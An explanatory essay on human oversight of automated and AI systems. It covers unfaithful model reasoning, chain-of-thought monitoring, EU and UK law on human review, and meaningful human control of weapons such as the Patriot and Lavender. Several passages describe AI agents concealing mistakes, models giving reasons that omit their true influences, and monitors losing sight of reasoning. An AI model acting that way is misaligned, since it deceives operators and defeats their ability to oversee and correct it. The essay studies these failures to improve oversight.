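(right and easy to judge + right and hard to judge + wrong and easy to judge + wrong and hard to judge) ÷ 4

An answer counts as easy if the reader could judge it correctly without seeing the reasoning. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would have 90% accuracy but a balanced score of 0.5, because they would misjudge every wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) keeps participants from scoring well by accepting everything, because it gives each of them as many wrong answers as right ones.

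Zhu and colleagues then used other language models as readers, after finding that these models' judgements agreed moderately well with the students'. More accurate models tended to score lower on verifiability, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. Training on human preferences may be partly responsible. When one small model was trained this way, readers' accuracy on its hard-to-judge wrong answers to a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the model's reasoning more fluent, including the reasoning behind its mistakes.

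Rewording the reasoning or adding expressions of doubt did not help, but adding information from outside the original answer did. For mathematics, this information came from having the model compare its reasoning with other attempts at the same problem and point out inconsistencies. For factual questions, it came from an external fact-check. This fits Fok and Weld's theory well, though someone who already has a reliable fact-check hardly needs the model's reasoning to judge the answer.

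Readers may also judge the reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed chains of reasoning and found that their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer. People who agreed more also detected fewer errors. This is a correlation, but it suggests that operators are least likely to read written reasoning carefully when they already expect the answer it supports.

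The written reasoning may also not reflect what produced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested this by giving models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, but they wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern, so a reader could not have discovered its influence from the text.

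For a mathematics problem, it may not matter whether an explanation is faithful to the model's actual reasoning, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more for an AI agent. If an agent asks for permission to delete a folder and explains that the files are duplicates, the operator can check whether they are. But to find out whether the agent is deleting them to conceal an earlier mistake, the operator needs to know its true reasons. Fok and Weld's argument that faithfulness is secondary applies to advice on a single decision and does not carry over well to supervising an agent with many chances to act.

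Mitchell and colleagues point out that in practice an overseer may be unable to find out why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. They also cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. An operator could therefore spend a lot of time reading an agent's entire reasoning and end up trusting it more than is warranted.

Developers also have software or people monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. A monitor can find useful clues even in incomplete reasoning, provided that the model still has to write down the steps that matter. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which the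 model learns from a large body of text. Monitors may therefore have less to read as base models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee the most capable models.

### Turning internal activity into text

If a model's own words are unreliable, researchers can try to examine its internal activity. This research, known as interpretability, has long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that this has proved difficult and that Anthropic's interpretability team is turning to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. A more tractable method is to translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models using tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough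 to be a primary line of defence.

A translation of this kind could reveal something that the model left out of its written reasoning. But the translation is itself machine output, and an operator who reads that an agent is "trying to hide a failed test" cannot check that sentence against billions of numbers. Only the developer, or an auditor with access to the model, can investigate how often such translations are right.

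The operator could still treat the sentence as a reason to run the test again. That would show whether the test fails, even if the translation was inaccurate. Used this way, the tool is an alarm, and it has the same weaknesses as the railway's classifier if real concealment is rare.

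## Human oversight as a legal requirement

An alarm, an explanation or a clear photograph helps only if somebody has the job of acting on it. Many organisations assign that job voluntarily. European law will soon require some of them to do so, and data-protection law already gives them a reason to have a person review a computer's output before a decision is made. How much these rules can achieve depends on what the person must do, and when.

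### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found that regulators and researchers use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, and proposed distinguishing them. Control prevents failures. Engineers exercise it beforehand by building limits into a system, and operators in real time by approving, changing or stopping what the system does. Oversight mostly means finding failures afterwards and correcting them through audits, appeals, incident reports and reviews of past decisions. Some oversight happens before release, such as when testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but someone must then add a control to prevent those weaknesses from causing harm.

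Built-in limits work only if engineers can specify in advance what the system must not do. Real-time control needs a person who understands the output and can act before it causes harm. A later review allows more time, but helps those affected only if the reviewer can detect the failure and undo it. A bank may still be able to reverse a fraudulent transfer the next day, but if a railway misses a crack, a train may derail before the review takes place.

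Under a rule that requires only "human oversight", operators may therefore have to do something impossible. A regulator may expect the supervisor in railway design C to prevent harm, but that supervisor sees speed limits only once they are in force and so can only review them. Some systems also work too fast for humans to control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, for which engineers rely on fixed limits instead. They say that people also cannot control a language model by watching it change the code of a complex program, because even the program's developers often don't know what a change will affect. That seems too strong for small changes, which programmers review every day, but the difficulty of predicting effects is a good reason to run tests as well.

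Review and control can overlap. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a production line is reviewing the machines' finished work, but is also part of the factory's control over what it ships. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, provided the company states what the check is for.

### What Article 14 asks of providers

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures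 for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both.

The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. They must enable the people overseeing the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

The first is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The word "relevant" makes the understanding part more realistic, since a track inspector needs to know that the classifier mistakes wet leaves for cracks, but not what its weights are. Monitoring for anomalies is harder, because an image of a missed crack is unflagged, just like images of sound track.

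Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weaker requirement than resisting it. The physicians in Pakistan who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had been trained to evaluate AI output critically. A provider might meet this requirement with an on-screen warning that does not change anyone's behaviour.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Interpreting an output is different from verifying it. An inspector can understand exactly what "83% probability of a crack" means but have no picture of the rail to check it against. Scrutiny depends most on evidence from outside the system, but the clause does not explicitly require the provider to supply it.

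Overseers must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Finally, they must be able to intervene or to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state".

The Act puts overriding an output and reversing it in the same clause, although overriding is a form of control and reversing is usually a later correction. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish law firm's commentary published by In Principle, the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło argues that the Act would in effect ban many high-risk systems if every output had to be reversible. He therefore reads the clause as offering alternatives. In his view, if nobody can undo an output, a person must be able to examine each case before the output takes effect and decide not to use the system.

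Wojdyło gives the example of a program that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating. A removed student loses the chance to take the exam, so an overseer would have to see each proposed removal first, with enough time to judge it. Wojdyło accepts that such checks will slow some systems down and may be very difficult for systems that manage critical infrastructure. This is one lawyer's reading, and he expects others to differ, but it gives operators more protection than one that would accept an audit the following month.

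### The two-person rule

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology.

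How much a second reviewer helps depends on how "separately" the two people work. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer always copies the first, the figure stays at 20%. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first one's decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows the other's decision. Parallel review reduces the reviewers' influence on each other, but two people looking at the same blurred image may still make the same mistake.

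### What Article 26 asks of deployers

Under Article 26, deployers must use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

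These duties would address some of the failures described earlier. For instance, the Polish managers who forbade advisers to override a profiling algorithm would have trouble showing that the advisers had the necessary authority. The Act is less clear about reviewers who have the authority but too little time to use it. "Necessary support" might include a reasonable caseload, but the Act sets no minimum time per case.

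Wojdyło finds a more basic gap in the Act, which specifies whom deployers must put in charge of oversight but never states outright that they must have a person oversee the system. He calls this an essential defect but concludes that the duty exists anyway, because deployers must follow instructions that include oversight measures. Some must also describe how they carry out those measures when they assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. This is a sensible reading of what lawmakers wanted, but it leaves the deployer's duty unclear when the provider's instructions are vague.

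### When the duties apply, and what guidance exists

As of December 2026, neither article applies. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices.

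The new regulation attributes the delay to standards, guidance and national authorities that were not ready in time. It also clarifies a grace period. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without extra obligations as long as the design stays the same. Some operators may therefore work for years with systems that were not designed to meet Article 14.

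Technical standards will determine much of what Article 14 means in practice. Manheim and Homewood worry that lawmakers have left it to bodies such as ISO and the European organisations CEN and CENELEC to define oversight well enough for the law to deliver the reassurance it promises. Companies that follow the official European standards will be presumed to comply. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a *Human oversight guideline* on the article. The 2025 EDPS briefing gives practical advice but expressly offers no legal interpretation.

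### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

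Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a human reviewer can argue that it no longer applies. This gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer catches any errors. European data-protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines from 2018, which require more than a token gesture and state that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

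In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, but the agency gave only a general outline and treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

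The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The court therefore treated the scoring as the stage at which the real choice occurs, even though an employee signs the refusal.

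*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies such arrangements by the number of points at which a person's answer can change the result, apart from stopping the process. "Trivial monitoring" has none, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In an "endpoint action", the person makes one choice at the end, for example among several routes. In an "involved interaction", the person and the machine take turns to settle the destination, stops and priorities. SCHUFA's lenders formally had an endpoint action, but in the view of Chiodo and colleagues, the court treated it as trivial monitoring.

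Chiodo and colleagues want the law to encourage involved interaction, in which a person and a machine take turns, partly because each question the machine asks reveals something about what it is doing. A series of questions can also make a large choice manageable. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million options (2²⁰), far too many to choose from in a list. But more questions do not guarantee more scrutiny, and users of coding agents can end up approving one prompt after another without examining them. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge the danger of fatigue, and also that taking turns more often makes it harder to work out afterwards whose contribution caused a mistake.

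The SCHUFA ruling sets no threshold for "strong" reliance, and agreement rates cannot settle the question. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. As with approvals of a coding agent's commands, the figure alone does not show carelessness. A better test is whether officers depart from the recommendation more often when it is wrong. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the decision is automated and design oversight accordingly.

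### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

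This wording makes explicit what European authorities had to infer from "solely", but failing the test has milder consequences than under EU law. A UK organisation can fully automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The UK test also focuses on human involvement in the decision, so it is unclear whether a UK court would treat a credit agency's score as a decision in its own right. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

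### How the railway designs would fare

Article 14 would probably not bind any of the railway designs directly. EU rail law is among the product laws that the AI Act leaves largely to their own regulators, and the EU expects those laws to incorporate matching requirements later. Data-protection law does not apply either, because the decisions concern rails rather than people. We can still use the designs to compare the duties if, for the last row of the table, we imagine a benefits office that processes claims in the same three ways.

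| Duty | Design A (inspector with written rules) | Design B (classifier flags photographs) | Design C (model sets speed limits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret and override outputs | No AI system to oversee | Flagged segments: yes, using the photograph. Unflagged segments: no, since nobody looks | Possible for a limit that seems unnecessary, if the supervisor can see the readings. Unlikely for a limit the model failed to impose |
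| Stop the system in a safe state | No AI system to stop | Easy if inspectors can go back to walking the line | Needs a fallback, such as a low speed limit everywhere |
| Judge irreversible outputs beforehand | The inspector does so | Flagged segments only | Only if limits, and decisions to set none, wait for approval |
| Avoid a solely automated decision about a person | Yes | Flagged claims: depends on how heavily the caseworker relies on the flag. Unflagged claims: no | No |

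Design B's weak point is again the unflagged track, where a missed crack could do irreversible harm. On Wojdyło's reading, the railway would need a person to look at every photograph, which would defeat the purpose of the classifier. Proportionality might excuse the railway from doing this, but protection would then depend on the classifier's low miss rate and on separate inspections, not on the inspector who reviews flags.

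In design C, a stop button could make matters worse. If stopping the model removed the speed limits it had set, trains would run at full speed over cracked rails. The provider has to decide in advance what "safe" means, and that decision is a control in Manheim and Homewood's sense.

### Green's objection

The policy scholar Ben Green doubts that rules requiring human oversight can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded from the evidence he reviewed that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can point to a human reviewer to defend a risk score it could not otherwise defend, and when the score does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that reviewer.

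Part of his evidence comes from experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In one, published in 2019, online workers read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They could not judge the accuracy of their own estimates or the algorithm's, and seeing the score raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

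A second experiment, with 2,140 people, covered both predictions and decisions about releasing defendants and granting home-improvement loans. Seeing risk scores led participants to give more weight to risk in their decisions. The reviewer was supposed to weigh the score against other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty, but seeing the score reduced how much those considerations counted relative to risk.

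These participants were not judges, and they had a few lines of text instead of a case file. Green also draws on research in real courts. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations for lenient bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level. This failure differs from automation bias because the judges did use their discretion, but in a way that increased unequal treatment.

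Other field evidence is more encouraging. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had information about the family besides the score. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people oversee algorithms badly when they have little other information, but not Green's broader conclusion that people cannot oversee them.

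His point about legitimacy holds even if some checks work. The EDPS describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which between 2016 and 2019 matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without reviewing them properly. Blame can also fall on the person nearest to the failure. Chiodo and colleagues point to the Tempe crash, after which prosecutors pursued the car's operator and not Uber.

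The AI Act partly anticipates this objection by requiring high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy and data quality as well as allow for oversight. A provider therefore cannot lawfully use a human reviewer to make up for a system that falls short of those standards. Green goes further: he wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval before adopting it.

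### Testing whether oversight works

The EDPS agrees with much of the diagnosis. In its briefing, it warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system, but it treats the failures as reasons to improve reviewers' working conditions. Reviewers need enough time, and they must be able to override the system without fearing for their position. Their training should include real examples of the system's mistakes, because there is evidence that exposure to failures reduces automation bias. Where time allows, they can record their own judgement before they see the system's. The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how operators behave, in addition to audits of the software.

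Airport security offers a model for such an audit. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. This keeps screeners alert and lets the airport measure how many threats they find.

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, neither the presence of a reviewer nor a large number of overrides is enough to show that oversight is effective. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions with a system that is wrong in 300. Its reviewers correct 35% of the wrong decisions, or 105, but they also overturn 1% of the 9,700 right ones, or 97. The office can report 202 overrides, but it still makes 300 − 105 + 97 = 292 mistakes, only eight fewer than without review.

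To estimate the 35%, the office could plant wrong scores among its files, as airports plant weapons in luggage to test screeners. It would need a fair number of them, because if reviewers caught 14 out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 50%. The office would also have to withdraw each planted score before it affected a claimant.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues includes a template on which organisations record who monitors what, which signals they receive, what they may do about a problem and which results they will measure. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to identify a risk that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other, which could also happen under the AI Act's two-person rule. The template can therefore help expose faults in a plan,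 but the researchers did not measure whether fewer harmful outputs got through.

Manheim and Homewood propose a similar record that also lists the conditions under which a check works and the date of its next review. These details matter when the use of a system changes. For example, a self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, but that safeguard disappears if the owner starts using the car to take children to school. They also insist that some systems cannot be adequately supervised, and that developers and deployers must argue, for each risk, that their checks are adequate.

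The replies come close to Green's proposal, since both would require evidence that a particular check works. The main differences are that Green wants the evidence before an agency adopts the system and wants the public to be able to reject it, while audits and planted errors mostly test oversight once the system is in use. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but does not specify an experiment to prove that they can. The standards could add one, though planted errors only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that testers anticipated.

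## Meaningful human control

The EU's AI Act exempts AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. Diplomats and campaigners have spent more than a decade debating a separate standard for weapons, called meaningful human control. It requires that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to people who understand their role in it. An operator who can check every output might provide this control, as might people who decided in advance what the system could do.

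### From a campaign group to the UN

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that in 2012 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) made the ban part of a broader demand that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) explained that such control must involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

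The idea soon reached the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to the delegates from Human Rights Watch and IHRC, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

Many speakers shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shorter phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. A person can have one of these kinds of control without another. For example, a commander who can switch a weapon off controls the system, but may be unable to choose what it hits in the next ten minutes.

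### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, defined the phrase more exactly with two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour.

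Both conditions adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their view, people can control what they do even if they could not have done otherwise at that moment, as long as the action comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. People can also be responsible for an action because of an earlier choice. For example, a driver too drunk to steer is still to blame for a crash because it traces back to a sober decision to start drinking.

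One way to test for tracking is to change a relevant fact and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Suppose a program recommends bombing a building because it has located an enemy unit's phones there, and an officer presses a button to approve. If a school class then moves in and the recommendation stays the same, the program does not respond to the reason that should stop the strike. The officer can make up for this only by finding out about the children in time to refuse. Even with the officer's approval, tracing also fails if neither the officer nor anyone further up the chain knows how often the program mistakes civilians' phones for soldiers'.

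Many railways have equipment that automatically brakes a train when it passes a red signal. Nobody approves the braking, but the equipment could still meet both conditions for meaningful human control, because it responds to the relevant fact and engineers who know its limits have accepted responsibility for it. A weapon might meet them in the same way if, for example, it could fire only at torpedoes approaching one particular ship.

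A system can therefore meet the two conditions without an operator scrutinising each output. The conditions still seem to require scrutiny from someone at some point, because a designer or commander can only know that a system responds to the right reasons by testing it against independent evidence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its software tracks objects by radar and classifies them, and it can either recommend firing or fire by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

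On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado that was returning to base. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The crew therefore saw a symbol for an incoming missile. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

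The crew had hardly any independent evidence. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily compare the track with what other units saw. The software used generic criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might have used. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

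The second case, on 2 April, involved a US Navy F/A-18. The analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that Patriot units had by then begun keeping their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire without a further human step. The screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The software was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, the officer's order in effect triggered the launch, although the officer meant only to prepare for one.

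Tracking failed in both cases. The crews had a strong reason to fire, to protect themselves and others from missiles, and a strong reason not to, to spare allied aircraft. The system responded to the first reason but could not reliably detect when the second applied. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill allied personnel.

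The result for the tracing condition is less clear. The board noted that the electronic identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. People higher up could therefore have understood the danger. The condition is met if one such person exists, even if the crew who have to decide know much less.

### AI-generated target lists in Gaza

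In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that reportedly rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army had approved wide use of its lists after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time.

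One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. According to the investigation, officers used this time mainly to check that the target was male, and were not required to examine the raw intelligence or why the machine had selected that person.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Outsiders cannot check the 20-second figure, and six officers may not be typical of everyone who did this work.

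If the officers' account is accurate, the review was too cursory to count as scrutiny. A 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked. Checking a target's sex could expose a mistake if the target was a woman, but not if the target was a policeman or a man who had inherited a militant's phone. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. If the military's account is accurate, analysts had independent grounds for judging each name, and the system did much less of the task.

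The officers' version also raises a problem for the tracking condition, which depends on whose reasons count. Lavender may have responded very well to commanders' wish for many targets quickly, but badly to the legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify *relevant moral* reasons, so the commanders' wish for volume seems not to be enough, but people at war often disagree about what is morally relevant. The tracing condition is easier to apply. If senior officers knew the error rate and approved the lists anyway, they bear more responsibility than the person who had 20 seconds to review each target.

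### The Red Cross's case for limits

The ICRC does not think a supervisor is enough to make an autonomous weapon predictable. Since 2021 it has called for a combination of bans and limits. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) again proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting others to targets that are military by nature, which include tanks but not houses that troops are using.

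| Limit | Example | Mistake it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Tanks or radars only | Attacking a house after the troops have left |
| Duration | Minutes, not days | Acting on a situation that has changed since someone activated the weapon |
| Area | One stretch of desert | Meeting objects that the commander never considered |
| Situation | No civilians present | Mistaking a bus for a military vehicle |

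Limits on where and how long a weapon may search can reduce wrongful attacks even if its software stays the same. Suppose the weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If it searches an empty road for ten minutes and passes two civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.002. If it searches the edge of a city for six hours and passes 5,000 civilian vehicles, the expected number is five. A supervisor would have the same screen and stop button on both missions, but only on the first could the commander predict with some confidence what the weapon would hit.

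At the UN talks in August and September 2026, the ICRC's delegate argued that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). The delegate also wanted the text to mention the number of engagements, meaning how many times a weapon may attack. The draft measures set no maximum area or duration, so a commander would still have to decide how tightly to limit both.

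The ICRC also wants people to supervise such weapons and be able to deactivate them in time. The limits matter most when people cannot do this. They would have helped less with the Patriot batteries, which were defending against missiles, a legitimate target. The batteries were dangerous because many friendly aircraft were flying in the same airspace.

### Judgment or control

The United States prefers a different phrase. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander who decides where and when to launch a weapon, knowing how it behaves, may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody can call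 the weapon back after launch.

This wording has an advantage over "meaningful human control" because it does not suggest that a person must steer the weapon. But it leaves the government that uses the weapon to decide what is appropriate, and an outsider would find it hard to show that a level of judgment was too low. The directive also requires testing, training and senior approval for some weapons, and these requirements may protect people more than the phrase does.

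Delegates in Geneva have tried to combine the two ideas. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the working draft for the talks, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked states whether this could include indirect control, exercised before the system selects a target.

By September 2026 the wording had become "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. According to the United Nations transcript, the UK replied that human mechanisms are only part of the controls that a lawful attack may need, and Israel welcomed the new order because the old one could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon. Israel listed system design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon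 among the ways to exercise judgment.

Both countries have a point, since a geographical limit built into a weapon is a form of control even if nobody is monitoring it. But states may count technical limits as control without asking whether any person understood and chose them. Bangladesh similarly warned that allowing "indirect" control could make human involvement remote or procedural.

### Where the talks stand

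The expert group's report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. This description could exclude a system like Lavender if a person orders each strike, however brief their review. But in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that a literal reading might also cover parts of a sensor network merely because they could contribute to an attack by an autonomous weapon. The report does not settle which reading is right.

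States also agreed to the report for different reasons. In the final session, Turkey said it understood that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to United Nations transcripts. In the preparatory talks for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia endorsed human control but said that each state should decide what form it takes. Austria regretted that a few delegations had secured the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

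That conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from the US, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome, while the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a significant step forward.

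The United States and China have made a separate and much vaguer commitment. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes China's account, which said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

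"Involved" is a weak word, because even an officer who approves 180 names an hour is involved in every decision. The United States and China had been more specific in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They at least specified which decision they meant, and a government can require a human to make that one without losing a battle because of a few seconds' delay.

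### Vagueness, speed and misplaced blame

Critics have complained from the start that "meaningful" could mean almost anything. Supporters can answer that law already relies on words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate", which courts and armies make more precise by applying them to cases. But such words become more precise only if somebody applies them, and military attacks seldom reach a court.

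Philosophers have tried to make the conditions precise enough for engineers. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply tracking to cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. They order reasons by how close they are to the car's behaviour. Wanting to brake now is very close, while wanting to get home safely is more distant. A designer can then ask which of these reasons the car responds to and whose they are. This clarifies the question, but engineers must still decide how reliably a system must respond, because the two conditions set no threshold.

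Speed is a more practical problem. At the talks, Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Its delegate said that in air defence, threats may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. This seems right, and it is why the ICRC speaks of controlling effects. People can decide in advance what the system may fire at, over what area and for how long, and then let it react.

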